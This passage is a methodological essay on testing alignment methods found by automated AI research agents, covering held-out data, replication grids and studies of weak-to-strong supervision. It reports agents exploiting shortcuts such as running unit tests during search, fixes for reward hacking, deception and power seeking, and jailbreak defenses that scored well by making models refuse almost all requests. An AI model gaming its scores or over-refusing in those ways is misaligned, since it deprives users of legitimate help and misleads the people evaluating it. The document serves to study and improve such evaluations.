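The order is only rough, because data and models can change independently. A method might work on math with the same Qwen models and fail on chat with Llama models. A larger student comes last because it is closest to the research goal of supervising models more capable than today's. Nobody can test a method on a model that does not exist yet, so even after this test, experimenters have to trust that the method will work on future models.

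Unfamiliar data does not count as held out if its scores guided the search. Wen and colleagues report that the April agents' ideas generalize well to the chat test data, which included the out-of-distribution sets RM-Bench and RewardBench 2. But the agents received a PGR covering all of this data after every submission, so the 0.97 is a search score. Evidence of transfer has to come from tests whose scores did not guide the search.

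### How a held-out dataset becomes a selection set

A dataset stays held out only until someone uses its scores to choose between methods. After that it is a *selection set*, and the winning method's score on it is biased upward.

Measurement noise can inflate the winning method's score, but so can picking a method that happens to suit the test dataset, and more test questions cannot fix that. Suppose three finalists each have an average PGR of 0.40 over all the datasets a team might care about, and each one's true PGR varies between datasets with a standard deviation of 0.20. If the team tries all three on a new dataset and keeps the best, the winner's PGR there will average about 0.57, even with unlimited questions and seeds. On the next dataset, it will average about 0.40.

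In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) separated selection from testing in a different kind of search at the company Weco AI. One agent repeatedly rewrote the code of a second agent, which does machine-learning research. The system ran each new version on a fixed set of tasks and kept the version if its solutions scored better on private data. In eight days, the system tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven, which raised the average private score from 0.703 to 0.778.

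The private data decided which versions survived, so the rise to 0.778 shows only what Srikanth and colleagues call first-order generalization, meaning that solutions an agent tuned on public scores also did well on private data for the same tasks. Second-order generalization means that the improved agent is also better on tasks that had no influence on its selection. To test this, they used four outside benchmarks, including one on weather forecasting, which was unlike anything in the search. On all four, the final version matched or beat an agent that Weco's staff had developed over two years.

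However, an earlier version, from step 47, beat the final one on two of the four benchmarks, including the weather task. As with the three finalists, the ranking of good candidates depended on the benchmark. If the team had reported whichever version did better on each benchmark, it would have turned all four tests into selection sets.

### Where the April methods transferred

Wen and colleagues tested two methods that agents had found on the chat data on the math and coding datasets. The agents' best method had a PGR of 0.94 on math and 0.47 on coding, according to Anthropic. The second reached 0.75 on math but made results worse on coding. The best method's coding score was about half its chat score but twice that of the best human-tuned baseline.

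This is evidence that the methods transfer to new task types, since neither dataset had guided the search that produced them. But it comes from only two methods and two datasets, and the models were the same Qwen pair throughout, so it doesn't show whether the methods transfer to other models. The two methods may also not be typical. Anthropic describes them as the agents' two highest-performing methods, while Wen and colleagues call them "representative" and identify only the first as the best.

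The researchers allowed themselves to retune each method's hyperparameters, the numerical settings chosen before training, but not to add or remove components. When agents had searched directly on the math and coding data, they had found shortcuts, such as running unit tests on the solutions. Methods from the chat search had no such step, and the rule against adding components kept it out. Data that is unsafe to search on can therefore still be used for testing, as long as the method's components are fixed first.

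Retuning can weaken the test in two ways. First, it can change the method itself. The overlap method, for example, adds four signals with adjustable weights, and setting one weight to zero in effect removes that signal. Second, the new datasets partly become selection sets if the experimenter compares settings by their PGR on them. Wen and colleagues do not say whether they did this. With a standard error of 0.10, the best of 20 equally good settings would look about 0.19 better than it was. An error of this size could not explain the PGR of 0.94, but it would matter for the 0.47 on coding.

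The test on Claude Sonnet 4 changed much more at once. Wen and colleagues used a different model, a dataset of preferences about chat helpfulness, and Anthropic's production training system. The posterior method's gain of 0.5 points was within the noise, and with so many changes, nobody can trace the failure to one cause. The researchers suspect the way they asked the model for its opinion, which was to make it choose A or B in a single token. They had not tried letting it reason before choosing.

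This trial on a production model covered only one idea, which the technical post shows was the posterior method, with a PGR of 0.78 on the chat data. Anthropic's announcement calls it the agents' most effective method, so someone who read only the announcement would wrongly conclude that the method that scored 0.94 on math had failed on a production model.

### The design of the August study

Anthropic's August study has the most complete published design for testing what agents find. Its current version is *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). In the first version, Chen and colleagues claimed that automated researchers can "reliably" mitigate alignment failures while preserving general capability. They have since dropped "reliably" from the title and added "well-characterized", and in the abstract they now claim only that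 the methods "largely" preserve capability. The main results are the same in both versions.

The task was to fix misbehaviour that benchmarks can already measure, rather than to supervise a strong model with a weak one, so there was no strong ceiling. A method's score was the share it closed of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect benchmark score, which is not comparable to PGR. The study's successful transfer does not show that weak-to-strong methods will transfer, but its way of separating searching, choosing and testing would work for either problem.

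For each of ten failures, they used three kinds of test:

- **Search set.** Agents optimized the geometric mean over three to five benchmarks, which drops to zero if any benchmark fails to improve. For jailbreaks, the benchmarks disguised harmful requests in three different ways, so a method had to cope with all of them.
- **Selection set.** A hidden benchmark, stored under a user account that the agents could not read, decided which of the leading methods to test further.
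- **Final test.** Petri, an open-source auditing tool, had Claude Sonnet 4.6 play a user who tries to provoke the failure in a newly invented scenario. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also acted as the judge, scoring the worst behaviour in the conversation from 1 (safe) to 10. Nobody used these scores to choose a method.

The hidden benchmark had to test the same cause of misbehaviour as the search benchmarks, but with different material. For instance, lying under pressure and lying when prompted to are both failures of honesty, but a fix for one may not affect the other. If the hidden benchmark tested the wrong kind of lying, a good method would seem not to transfer.

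The table shows each failure's result on the search benchmarks, and what changed in the hidden benchmark and in the later test on a larger model.

| Failure | Gap closed in search | New in the hidden benchmark | Small model → larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 96% | Dataset | Qwen 2B → Qwen 4B |
| Deception | 82% | Dataset | Gemma 2B → Gemma 9B |
| Prompt injection | 79% | Dataset and format | Qwen 2B → Qwen 4B |
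| Jailbreaks | 67% | Dataset | Phi 3.8B → Olmo 7B |
| Social bias | 60% | Dataset and format | Olmo 7B → Phi 14B |
| Privacy violation | 57% | A different regulation, same benchmark | Phi 3.8B → Phi 14B |
| Power seeking | 41% | Different games, same benchmark | Llama 3B → Phi 14B |
| Hallucination | 40% | Dataset | Llama 3B → Llama 8B |
| Concealing uncertainty | 39% | Dataset | Olmo 7B → Phi 14B |
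| Sycophancy | 26% | Dataset | Qwen 2B → Qwen 4B |

The method at the top of the search leaderboard beat the untrained model on all ten hidden benchmarks, which were not used to select it. In the Petri audits, the selected methods were safer than the untrained models for almost every failure and conversation length. The gains also carried over to models between 1.8 and 4.7 times larger.

Beating an untrained model is a low bar. In weak-to-strong training, it is equivalent to beating the supervisor, but not necessarily any existing method. In four of the larger-model tests, including the one with the 4.7-fold increase, the model family changed along with the size. Their success is therefore stronger evidence than success after a change of size alone, but a failure would have been hard to explain. The main larger-model results also use the same hidden benchmark that had helped to choose the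 method, so they test it on a new model but not on new questions. The Petri audits of the larger models avoid this problem, and they also favoured the agents' methods.

The check on general capability is also weak. Scores on IFEval, a test of following explicit instructions, fell for all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases, although Anthropic's summary describes the fixes as working "without degrading capabilities". Chen and colleagues rejected a method only if its score was clearly below the untrained model's, and with 200 questions this took a drop of roughly 11 to 13 points. They acknowledge that the check can rule out a collapse but cannot show that capability is unchanged. Any pass mark of "not significantly worse" has this problem, because it is easier to meet on a smaller test.

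In two other parts of the study, the agents optimized Petri scores directly. One was the week-long search on ten failures at once. In the other, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model. In both cases, the reported scores come from the same kind of audit that guided the search, so Petri was no longer a final test.

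### What the last part of a search adds

Chen and colleagues also checked whether better search scores meant better audit scores. For deception and prompt injection, they took methods from four places on the leaderboard and ran 100 audits on each. Lower audit scores are safer.

| Model | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom of the leaderboard | 8.1 | 7.8 |
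| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Around the median | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Best method | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Almost all of the improvement came from moving from the bottom of the leaderboard to the middle. On deception, the best method was no safer than the median one, and the worst was less safe than the untrained model despite its positive search score. Chen and colleagues caution that testing four methods on two failures is not enough to tell whether the gains stop or continue slowly. The small models may also have been close to the safest behaviour they could learn.

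If weak-to-strong searches follow the same pattern, it would be a mistake to take only the top few methods to the selection set. They are often variations on one idea, and a simpler method from the middle of the leaderboard could transfer just as well.

### Searching on a single benchmark

The strongest evidence for using several search datasets comes from runs in which the agents had only one. A team of agents searched for a fix for prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions hidden in the material it is processing, but their methods were scored on one benchmark instead of the usual set. The best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. Of two other prompt-injection benchmarks, it closed 2.0% of the gap on one and made the model worse on the other (−11.9%).

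Chen and colleagues repeated this on a larger scale with jailbreaks. Three teams of eight agents worked on the same model, Phi-4-mini, and each team used a different benchmark as its score. They trained and scored 453 methods in all. On the teams' own benchmarks, the median agent's best method closed 69%, 24% and 79% of the gap. But when each team's winning method was tested on the three benchmarks it had not searched on, the average change was within 0.03 of zero for all three teams. Each winning method did better on one unseen benchmark and worse on the other two.

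A single benchmark also gave high scores to methods that resisted jailbreaks by making the model refuse nearly everything, and the researchers had to reject these methods. On one benchmark, the rejected methods closed 80% of the gap, compared with 29% for the accepted ones. In the most extreme case, the model complied with only 6% of harmless requests, when the required minimum was 58%.

All three benchmarks measured refusal of harmful requests, so this was a failure to transfer to a new dataset for the same task, which is a much smaller change than moving from chat to coding. That makes the 0.94 on math in April more surprising, because those agents had also searched on only one task. Combining several datasets in the chat score may have helped, and weak-to-strong methods may depend less on the wording of a particular benchmark. Nobody has yet published the same ablation for weak supervision,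 with some teams searching on one task and others on several.

### A protocol for eight datasets and four model pairs

Neither study gives a complete plan for weak-to-strong research, so here is a worked example. It separates roles as the August study does, and its numbers are illustrative.

Suppose a team has three chat preference datasets, two math verification datasets, two coding datasets and one set of science questions. It also has four model pairs:

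- **Pair 1** has a half-billion-parameter supervisor and a four-billion-parameter student from the same family.
- **Pair 2** has similar sizes but comes from a second family.
- **Pair 3** has similar sizes but comes from a third family.
- **Pair 4** has the same supervisor as Pair 1, with a 32-billion-parameter student from the same family.

Comparing Pair 3 with Pair 1 shows the effect of a new family, and comparing Pair 4 with Pair 1 shows the effect of size. The team then divides the datasets and pairs as follows:

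| Role | Datasets | Model pairs | Combinations | Who sees the scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search set | Chat 1, Math 1, Code 1 | Pair 1 | 3 | The agents |
| Selection set | Chat 2, Math 2 | Pairs 1 and 2 | 4 | The team, after the search ends |
| Final test | Chat 3, Code 2, Science | Pairs 1, 3 and 4 | 9 | The team, once for each finalist |

The science questions are a new task type, and Pairs 3 and 4 appear only in the final test. Chat 3 and Code 2 are new datasets for tasks the agents have already searched on.

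Before the search, someone reads about 25 examples from each dataset to check the labels, as Chen and colleagues did for their benchmarks. The team sets aside 4,000 test questions per dataset, then trains the weak supervisor and the ceiling model for all 16 combinations, with three seeds each. It replaces any combination where the gap between the two is under 10 points. This doesn't use up the final test, because no candidate method is involved.

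**2. The team writes down the rules.** It fixes the pass mark, the baselines and the settings that it may retune. Each finalist and baseline gets ten settings per combination, and the team chooses among them without gold labels, for example by agreement with weak labels on examples held out of training. This guide is imperfect, but a real supervisor would have it.

**3. Search.** The agents receive as their score the geometric mean of their PGRs on the three search datasets, or zero if any PGR is zero or below. They never learn which datasets or models are in the other two roles.

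**4. Choose a finalist and a runner-up.** The team picks eight candidates of different kinds, including some from the middle of the leaderboard. It reads their code, discards any that bypass the weak supervisor, and runs the rest and the baselines on the four selection combinations. The candidate with the largest average gain over the best baseline becomes the finalist, and the next becomes the runner-up. The team freezes the code of both and of the best baseline. It does not report the finalist's selection score as a finding, because even if all eight candidates were equally good, random variation in the sampled questions alone would make the winner look about 0.05 better than it is.

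**5. Run the final test.** The team trains the finalist and the baseline on all nine combinations with three new seeds, which takes 54 runs. At two hours each, the runs take 108 hours of computing, although those with the larger student will take longer. A finalist that averages 16 students would need 432 runs of its own instead of 27.

The finalist passes if its average gain over the baseline is at least 0.10 PGR on each of the three model pairs and no student is clearly worse than its weak supervisor. With 4,000 questions and a 10-point gap, the standard error of the difference between two students' PGRs is about 0.07 on one dataset, assuming one student is right and the other wrong on 20% of the questions. Averaging over three datasets reduces it to about 0.04. A method no better than the baseline would therefore have less than a 1% chance of reaching 0.10 on a given pair, counting only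 the sampling of questions. Training randomness adds further error, so the team uses three seeds.

### When a finalist fails

Suppose the final test gives these gains in PGR over the baseline:

| Dataset | Pair 1 (search models) | Pair 3 (new family) | Pair 4 (larger student) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat 3 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| Code 2 | 0.21 | −0.06 | 0.08 |
| Science | 0.26 | −0.01 | 0.11 |
| Average | 0.29 | 0.03 | 0.14 |

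The method fails because most of its advantage disappears with a new model family, though it works on new data and on a larger student. The average of all nine gains is 0.15, so a pass mark on that average would have hidden the problem.

The team should first rule out a mistake in its code by rerunning the finalist on the three search combinations with new seeds. If the old scores don't return, either the code has changed or the original scores were lucky. The team may repair a fault found in these reruns or in the training logs, such as a crashed run, and then repeat the final test, but a low score on that test is not in itself a reason to change anything.

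If there is no fault, the team may test the runner-up once, in the form it froze before the final test began. This at most doubles the chance that a worthless method passes by luck, which is acceptable if the team reports both results. The team must not adjust the runner-up in response to the finalist's failure or keep testing candidates until one passes, because either would turn the final test into a selection set.

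The data above fit the hypothesis that the finalist works within one model family, but the team formed that hypothesis after seeing the results, so it needs its own test. The team could use another size of model from the same family and a dataset that it has not used. Meanwhile, it should publish all nine gains, including the negative ones, so that others can see where the method stopped working.

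If the runner-up also fails, the team can add the final-test data and models to the search set for a second round. Pair 3 would be especially useful there because it exposed a weakness that Pair 1 could not. But the second round needs a new final test, with at least two or three unused datasets and an unused model family. The team has already assigned all eight of its datasets, so it can't run that round until it finds or builds more.

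## Replicating a weak-to-strong improvement across datasets and model pairs

Researchers have proposed weak-to-strong methods since 2023, and other groups have tested several of them on new data and models. Their results show how often an improvement lasts when the setting changes, which makes them a useful benchmark for methods that agents find. The most widely tested method is the confidence term from the first weak-to-strong experiments.

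### The first two methods

Burns and colleagues tested plain fine-tuning on weak labels on 22 language datasets, chess puzzles, and the comparisons of chat replies that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT. On the language tasks, PGR rose with the size of the student and was often above 50% for the largest students. On chess, it could exceed 40% when supervisor and student were close in size, but it was near zero for the smallest supervisors and fell as the student grew. On chat replies, it was usually about 10% and almost never above 20%.

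The confidence term trains the student towards a mixture of the weak label and its own current verdict, which is 0 or 1. The verdict's weight rises from zero over the first fifth of training, so the student mostly learns from the weak labels until it has picked up the task. The weight then stays at 0.5, or at 0.75 for the largest students. In each batch, the method sets the cut-off between the two verdicts so that exactly half of the examples get each.

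This last step assumes that the two answers are equally common, which was true of the language datasets because the researchers had balanced them. The step made little difference for most datasets and model pairs but helped significantly for a few. Similar confidence losses gave bad results on very unbalanced data. If 99% of the commands in a dataset are safe, a student that has to label half of them malicious will learn to raise false alarms. Burns and colleagues advise estimating the true proportion from the weak labels in such cases, but this works only if the supervisor gets the proportion roughly right.

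The term also did little or made things worse on some of the 22 datasets, particularly when the gap was small or when larger models did worse than smaller ones even with gold labels.

Bootstrapping splits a wide gap between supervisor and student into several narrow ones. In the chess experiments, the smallest model labelled 50,000 puzzles for a slightly larger one, which labelled 50,000 new puzzles for a third, which then labelled the data for the largest. This helped because plain fine-tuning on chess worked well across narrow gaps and badly across wide ones. On the other two kinds of task, PGR did not fall as the gap widened, which probably explains why smaller steps helped little or not at all.

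Burns and colleagues also reported no improvement over plain fine-tuning from stronger weight decay, dropout, LoRA, averaging the model's weights during training, or penalising the student for changing its answer when a question was rephrased. They had not fully tuned these methods and noted that some might still work.

### The confidence term in other settings

The table compares the confidence term with plain fine-tuning on the same weak labels. The win counts for Jeon and colleagues and for Le and colleagues are calculated here from their published accuracies.

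| Setting | Result for the confidence term |
|---|---|
| 22 language datasets, widest gap (Burns and colleagues) | Median PGR up from about 25% to nearly 80% |
| The same datasets, smaller students | Slightly worse |
| 21 datasets, Qwen supervisor and Llama student (EleutherAI) | Better on 16, but no significant gain on average |
| 3 question-answering datasets, GPT-2 as supervisor (Lang and colleagues) | Better on 2 |
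| 4 image datasets (Jeon and colleagues) | Better on 3 |
| 7 comparisons on reviews and medical exam questions (Jeon and colleagues) | Better on 1 |
| 6 preference datasets and 2 model families, tested on the training dataset (Le and colleagues) | Better in 6 of 12 |
| The same students, tested on other preference datasets | Better in 9 of 24 |

On the preference data, the term did not reliably improve accuracy. It lowered accuracy on the training dataset by 0.55 points on average and raised it on new datasets by 0.10. Jeon and colleagues found similarly mixed results for bootstrapping, which beat plain fine-tuning on three of the four image datasets but in only one of the seven text comparisons.

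One possible reason is the size of the gap between supervisor and student. The models in the original experiments spanned seven orders of magnitude of pretraining compute, while later groups have mostly used students 5 to 30 times larger than their supervisors. But Jeon and colleagues also paired a half-billion-parameter supervisor with a 70-billion-parameter medical model, where the confidence term scored 27.54% against 27.57% for plain fine-tuning. So a wide gap may be necessary for the large gains, but it isn't sufficient.

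A near-repeat of the original experiment with AlexNet as supervisor gave a clearer answer, since the student clearly outperformed its supervisor both times. The original PGR was 0.42, and the accuracies that Jeon and colleagues report for plain fine-tuning give 0.61, which is about 45% higher. Two careful groups can differ by roughly this much on the same task.

Jeon and colleagues' image and text results come from tests in which the supervisor usually had to label unfamiliar data. Plain fine-tuning failed on 11 of their 19 kinds of image corruption, so they designed a method called RAVEN for this situation. RAVEN trains the student on labels from several weak models and learns during training how much weight to give each one. Training starts with only the examples on which all the weak models agree, because otherwise the student might favour whichever supervisor is closest to its own initial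 predictions. By the end, RAVEN usually gave the most weight to the most accurate supervisor, even though it had no gold labels.

On satellite photographs, plain fine-tuning scored 25.68%, just below the weak supervisor's 26.18%. RAVEN with three supervisors reached 29.46%, still far below the ceiling of 59.72%. RAVEN had the highest accuracy in every out-of-distribution image and text comparison. On ordinary photographs, where the data resembled the supervisor's training data, the confidence term scored slightly higher than RAVEN with three supervisors (68.26% against 67.90%).

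Results from a single setting can be misleading. A rival method in the same study, which uses Bayesian statistics to estimate how far to trust each of several weak models, came second only to RAVEN when the supervisors were three different kinds of image model. But in all seven text comparisons, its students did worse than their supervisors.

### ANCHOR on six preference datasets

Le and colleagues ran the most thorough replication test so far. They used three datasets about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. For each dataset, they trained a supervisor and a student, then tested the student on that dataset and on the other two in its category. They ran three seeds for each of two model pairs, one Llama (1 and 8 billion parameters) and one Qwen (1.7 and 8 billion).

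The datasets differ in several ways. For example, people made the judgements in HelpSteer3, while GPT-4 supplied the ratings behind UltraFeedback, and prompts average 565 tokens in HelpSteer3 but 162 in Anthropic Helpful. However, the share of pairs in which the preferred reply is the longer one varies little among datasets of the same type. It is 56% to 59% in all three helpfulness datasets and 34% to 43% in the harmlessness ones. A student that had merely learned to prefer short replies would therefore keep part of its score on every harmlessness dataset, and this test would not expose it.

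Students often did well on the dataset they were trained on and badly on others. With plain fine-tuning, they fell an average of 1.0 point short of the ceiling on their training dataset and 6.4 points short on a new one. Most of the loss on new datasets did not come from weak supervision, because students trained on gold labels would still have fallen 5.2 points short. The weak labels added 1.15 points to the loss with plain fine-tuning, 1.05 with the confidence term and 2.83 with SEAM, the method based on the strong model's rationales.

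Their own method, ANCHOR, is meant to reduce this loss by keeping the student close to what it learned in pretraining. It keeps a frozen copy of the strong model and adds a penalty to the training objective:

loss = loss on weak labels + λ × distance from the frozen copy

The distance is the average squared difference between the two models' final-layer activations on the words of each reply, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty adds about 14% to training time. With ANCHOR, the loss due to weak labels fell to 0.23 points.

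Le and colleagues report that ANCHOR was best or tied for best in 41 of 60 comparisons with the three other methods. These comparisons are far from independent, since they come from 12 trained students per method. Each student was scored by its gain on its own dataset and by two measures on each of two new datasets. Those two measures are identical whenever a student does at least as well as its supervisor on its own dataset, as ANCHOR's students always did. By plain accuracy, ANCHOR came closest to the ceiling in 11 of the 24 tests on new datasets, while a method no better than the others would be expected to do so in about six.

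Against plain fine-tuning alone, ANCHOR was more accurate on the training dataset in 11 of 12 cases and tied in the other. On new datasets, it was more accurate in 10 of 12 tests for Llama and 7 of 12 for Qwen, with an average gain of 0.92 points. These counts come from the study's full accuracy table, which differs from its summary in a few figures.

That average depends heavily on one result. The team chose λ from three values using Llama models trained on HelpSteer3, then kept it fixed everywhere else. This is good practice, but the Llama and HelpSteer3 results therefore helped shape the method, and they include the largest gain, 6.73 points. Without those two tests, the average gain on new datasets is 0.56 points. The best λ was the smallest they tried, so a smaller one might have worked better.

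The researchers then checked whether simpler ways of limiting fine-tuning would do as well. They tried stopping training early based on a validation set, using a smaller LoRA adapter, and keeping only 75% of the change that fine-tuning made to the weights, which is called weight interpolation. The table shows the average change in accuracy on two new datasets, in points, compared with plain fine-tuning. Both columns use HelpSteer3 for training.

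| Method | Llama pair | Qwen pair |
|---|---|---|
| Weight interpolation | +1.6 | −2.1 |
| Early stopping | +1.9 | −1.9 |
| Smaller adapter | +1.4 | −3.6 |
| ANCHOR | +4.9 | +1.0 |

All four methods helped with the Llama pair, but three of them did harm with the Qwen pair on the same data, so testing only the Llama pair would have been misleading. ANCHOR's average for Qwen includes a gain of 4.5 points on UltraFeedback and a loss of 2.6 on Anthropic Helpful, where its students scored below their own supervisor. Changing λ or the layer did not fix this. As the earlier scoring example showed, a Qwen model trained on gold labels from HelpSteer3 also does worse than the small supervisor on Anthropic Helpful, so better use of the weak labels probably could not have solved the problem.

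Le and colleagues also tested the finished reward models on a task they might do in practice, choosing the best of four replies. Averaged over three training datasets, ANCHOR's models picked the top reply 2.2 percentage points more often than plainly trained ones. This test used only Llama models and UltraFeedback, so it has the same weakness as any other single cell.

### When the data mix changes

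Two datasets for the same task can give opposite results because a shortcut is more common in one than in the other. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) analyzes this effect in a simplified case where both models fit a linear model to pretrained features. The data have a majority group, where the shortcut holds, and a minority group, where it doesn't. In chat data, the shortcut might be to prefer the longer reply, and the minority would be the pairs in which the shorter reply is better.

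The result depends on the minority's share of the supervisor's labelled data (η_ℓ) and of the student's unlabelled data (η_u). If the shares are equal, the student always outperforms its supervisor once it has enough weak labels. If they differ, the student can fail even with unlimited weak labels, and its gain tends to shrink as (η_u − η_ℓ)² grows. For example, if the minority makes up 5% of the supervisor's data, the squared difference is 0.01 when it makes up 15% of the student's data and 0.16 when it makes up 45%.

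Liu and colleagues found the same pattern in experiments with real classification tasks. Their remedy is to retrain the student on the examples it is most confident about after the first round of training, using generalized cross-entropy, a loss that gives less influence to labels to which the student assigns low probability. They report consistent gains over plain fine-tuning with ten model pairs on image benchmarks such as Waterbirds, in which the background usually matches the kind of bird. Burns and colleagues had tried the same loss without success, but they used it with ordinary weak labels and didn't first select confident examples. The two results therefore don't conflict, and they show that a failed method may be worth trying again in a different setting.

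The methods that Canavan and colleagues tested also failed because of the balance of a dataset and its most noticeable features, and none was reliable across the three harder kinds of data that the team built. The team also tried two fixes: combining several probes, in the hope that at least one had found the truth, and training a probe on both unlabelled hard examples and labelled easy ones.

Both fixes helped in some cases. An ensemble of probes stopped following the political leaning of statements when the task was to judge whether they were factually correct. The same kind of ensemble did not help on online comments, where toxicity was the distracting feature. One few-shot method marked every politically liberal answer as correct. Canavan and colleagues point out that nobody would notice such a failure on a real task without gold labels, which is a strong reason to test for it beforehand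 on as many different datasets as possible.

### Running a replication grid

A replication grid crosses datasets with model pairs, and the experimenter runs the new method and its baselines in every cell, once per seed. Six datasets, three model pairs and three seeds require 54 students per method, plus 54 weak supervisors and 54 ceiling models. Comparing the new method with two baselines therefore takes 270 training runs. The complete study by Le and colleagues used about 2,400 GPU-hours.

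She should choose datasets made by different teams and list them before running anything. Two datasets from the same team and the same collection process count as little more than one. The model pairs should include at least two families, and both narrow and wide gaps between the weak and strong models, since changing these reversed results above.

As with the testbed's baselines, every method in the grid should get the same tuning effort, including tuning of the number of passes through the data. Le and colleagues trained all their students for three passes. Burns and colleagues found that students often begin to copy their supervisor's errors within a single pass, so three may be too many for plain fine-tuning and may make a method that resists overfitting look better by comparison. Stopping early helped the Llama students trained with plain fine-tuning but made the Qwen ones worse.

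Tuning also needs labels or some substitute for them, and the experimenter should declare which she used. The published studies differ.

| Study | What the researchers tuned | What they used for tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Burns and colleagues | The settings of their methods | Smaller models and 8 of the 22 language datasets |
| Burns and colleagues | When to stop training, on language tasks | Weak labels on held-out questions |
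| Le and colleagues | The strength of ANCHOR's penalty | Validation data from one dataset, then fixed everywhere |
| Jeon and colleagues | Learning rate, length of training and RAVEN's first phase | Validation loss, separately for each experiment |
| Canavan and colleagues | Which layer the probes read | The accuracy of one probe method on unmodified math data |
| Canavan and colleagues | Whether a probe's high score means "true" or "false" | Whichever reading ranked the statements better |

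Tuning once and fixing the settings shows what a user would get on a new task without further tuning. Tuning in every cell shows the best the method can do, but a user can match that only with similar validation data. The last row gives the probes information from gold labels, so their results look slightly better than a real supervisor could achieve. That is acceptable in a study whose main finding is that the methods fail, but not in one that claims success.

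The cells used for tuning should stay in the published table, clearly marked, and out of the final count.

### Why more seeds cannot replace more datasets

If a new method is no better than its baseline, and so equally likely to win or lose on any dataset, the chance that it wins on all n datasets is (1/2)ⁿ. This is the sign test, which uses only the direction of each result.

| Result | Chance if the method is no better |
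|---|---|
| Wins on 2 of 2 datasets | 1 in 4 |
| Wins on 3 of 3 | 1 in 8 |
| Wins on 5 of 5 | 1 in 32 |
| Wins on at least 4 of 5 | about 1 in 5 |
| Wins on at least 9 of 10 | about 1 in 93 |

With two datasets, a worthless method has a one in four chance of winning on both. Running a hundred seeds on each would not change this, because extra seeds only measure more precisely how the method does on those two datasets. A worthless method may happen to suit both, and it would then keep winning on them with every new seed.

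The same holds for the average gain. Suppose a method's true gain varies between datasets with a standard deviation of 0.20 PGR, and retraining with a new seed adds a random error of 0.10. An experimenter can afford 30 runs:

- With 2 datasets and 15 seeds each, the standard error of the average gain is about 0.14.
- With 10 datasets and 3 seeds each, it is about 0.07.
- With 30 datasets and a single seed each, it is about 0.04.

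Three seeds for each combination of dataset and model pair is a sensible minimum, because with one seed you can't tell whether a surprising result comes from the dataset or a bad run.

Adding model pairs doesn't make up for having few datasets either. If a method wins on five datasets with each of two model pairs, those ten wins aren't independent, because the same five datasets appear twice. It is safer to average each dataset's gain over the model pairs and then count datasets. By this count, ANCHOR beats plain fine-tuning on all six training datasets. Excluding HelpSteer3, which was used for tuning, it wins on all five of the others, which would happen by chance one time in 32 if wins and losses were equally likely. The evidence about model families is much thinner, because there were only two.

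The sign test ignores how large each win is. EleutherAI's 16 wins on 21 datasets would happen by chance about once in 75 trials, yet its average gain was not significant. Both findings can be right if the confidence term usually helps a little and sometimes hurts a lot. An experimenter should therefore report the average gain and the worst cell along with the number of wins.

The test is also likelier to pass a worthless method when many are tried. If ten worthless methods are each tried on five datasets, the chance that at least one wins on all five is about 27%. The test can miss good methods too, since one that helps on 80% of datasets will win on all five only a third of the time. A method that wins on four of five has therefore not failed, and it makes sense to test it on more datasets.

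### Reporting partial success

Most of the methods above work in some cells and fail in others, so a single verdict of "replicated" or "failed" would be wrong for almost all of them. It is more useful to give the results in a form that a reader could check. For ANCHOR, this might be:

Across six preference datasets and two model families, ANCHOR was 1.1 points more accurate than plain fine-tuning on the dataset it trained on, and never worse. On datasets it had not trained on, it was 0.9 points more accurate on average, or 0.6 excluding the setting used for tuning. It was worse in 7 of 24 such tests, by up to 2.6 points.

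The experimenter can then name the conditions under which the method seems to help.

| Method | Seems to help when | Little or no help when |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence term | The student is far larger than its supervisor and the two answers are about equally common | The gap is small, or the task is judging preferences |
| Bootstrapping | Plain fine-tuning works across narrow gaps but not wide ones, as on chess | PGR does not fall as the gap widens |
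| RAVEN | Several supervisors face unfamiliar data and vary in accuracy | The supervisors already know the kind of data |
| ANCHOR | A reward model has to work on data similar to its training data, or moderately different | Even gold labels from the training data do not transfer |

A condition is most useful if users can check it without gold labels before using the method. They can easily look up the relative size of two models and use a supervisor's labels to estimate roughly how balanced the answers are. Checking whether PGR falls as the gap widens requires gold labels, so users would have to guess from similar tasks.

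After seeing the results, an experimenter can easily find conditions that seem to explain where a method works, but they are often wrong. The confidence term won in 6 of the 12 cells where Le and colleagues tested it on its training dataset. Suppose those wins were pure chance, and someone looked for an explanation among ten unrelated features of the cells, such as prompt length or number of examples, each of which splits the 12 cells in half. There is a 57% chance that at least one feature would put five or more of the six wins on the same side. That feature would look like a plausible explanation, but results from the next six cells would probably contradict it.

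Testing a proposed condition therefore requires new cells, chosen so that the condition holds in about half of them, and a prediction made in advance for each. The condition from Liu and colleagues is well suited to this because it comes from a calculation as well as a pattern in past results, and because an experimenter who knows which examples belong to the minority can create it deliberately. She can keep the task and models constant, change only the minority's share of the student's data, and see whether the gain shrinks as predicted.

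## Finding out why a method works

A team can replicate a method and find that it works on six datasets and fails on two, but still have to guess whether it will work on a ninth. The team can keep testing and use whatever scores best, or it can work out why the method succeeds and check whether the same reason applies in the new setting. The April search gives some support to each approach.

### The case for maximizing the score

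A common objection to automated researchers is that they lack research taste, the ability to recognise a promising idea before testing it. Wen and colleagues reply that if only the final results count, a search may need diverse ideas more than good taste. Their agents succeeded in many directions that the researchers had expected to fail, so a person choosing the directions would have ruled out some that worked.

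The August study by Chen and colleagues gives similar evidence. Its human participants tried to fix seven failures. For three of these, none of their ideas both passed the check on general capability and improved every benchmark in the score. Even experienced researchers' first guesses were often wrong.

Wen and colleagues also suggest that estimating the probability that each weak label is correct sounds elegant but might do worse than simple self-distillation, in which a model trains on its own predictions. Their published results are mixed on whether elegant methods do worse than plain ones. The posterior method, which estimates these probabilities, had the second-highest PGR of the five methods they describe, well ahead of the much plainer curriculum method. The epiplexity method, which borrows the most from theory, came last.

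This argument for trial and error only works when trials are quick. If each trial in April had taken a week instead of under two hours, the agents could have run fewer than five in their 800 hours. Chen and colleagues expect that some harder failures will appear only when a model works for days, and that researchers will need many long runs to observe them. With so few trials, a team's choice of which ideas to test would matter much more.

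### When the gold labels run out

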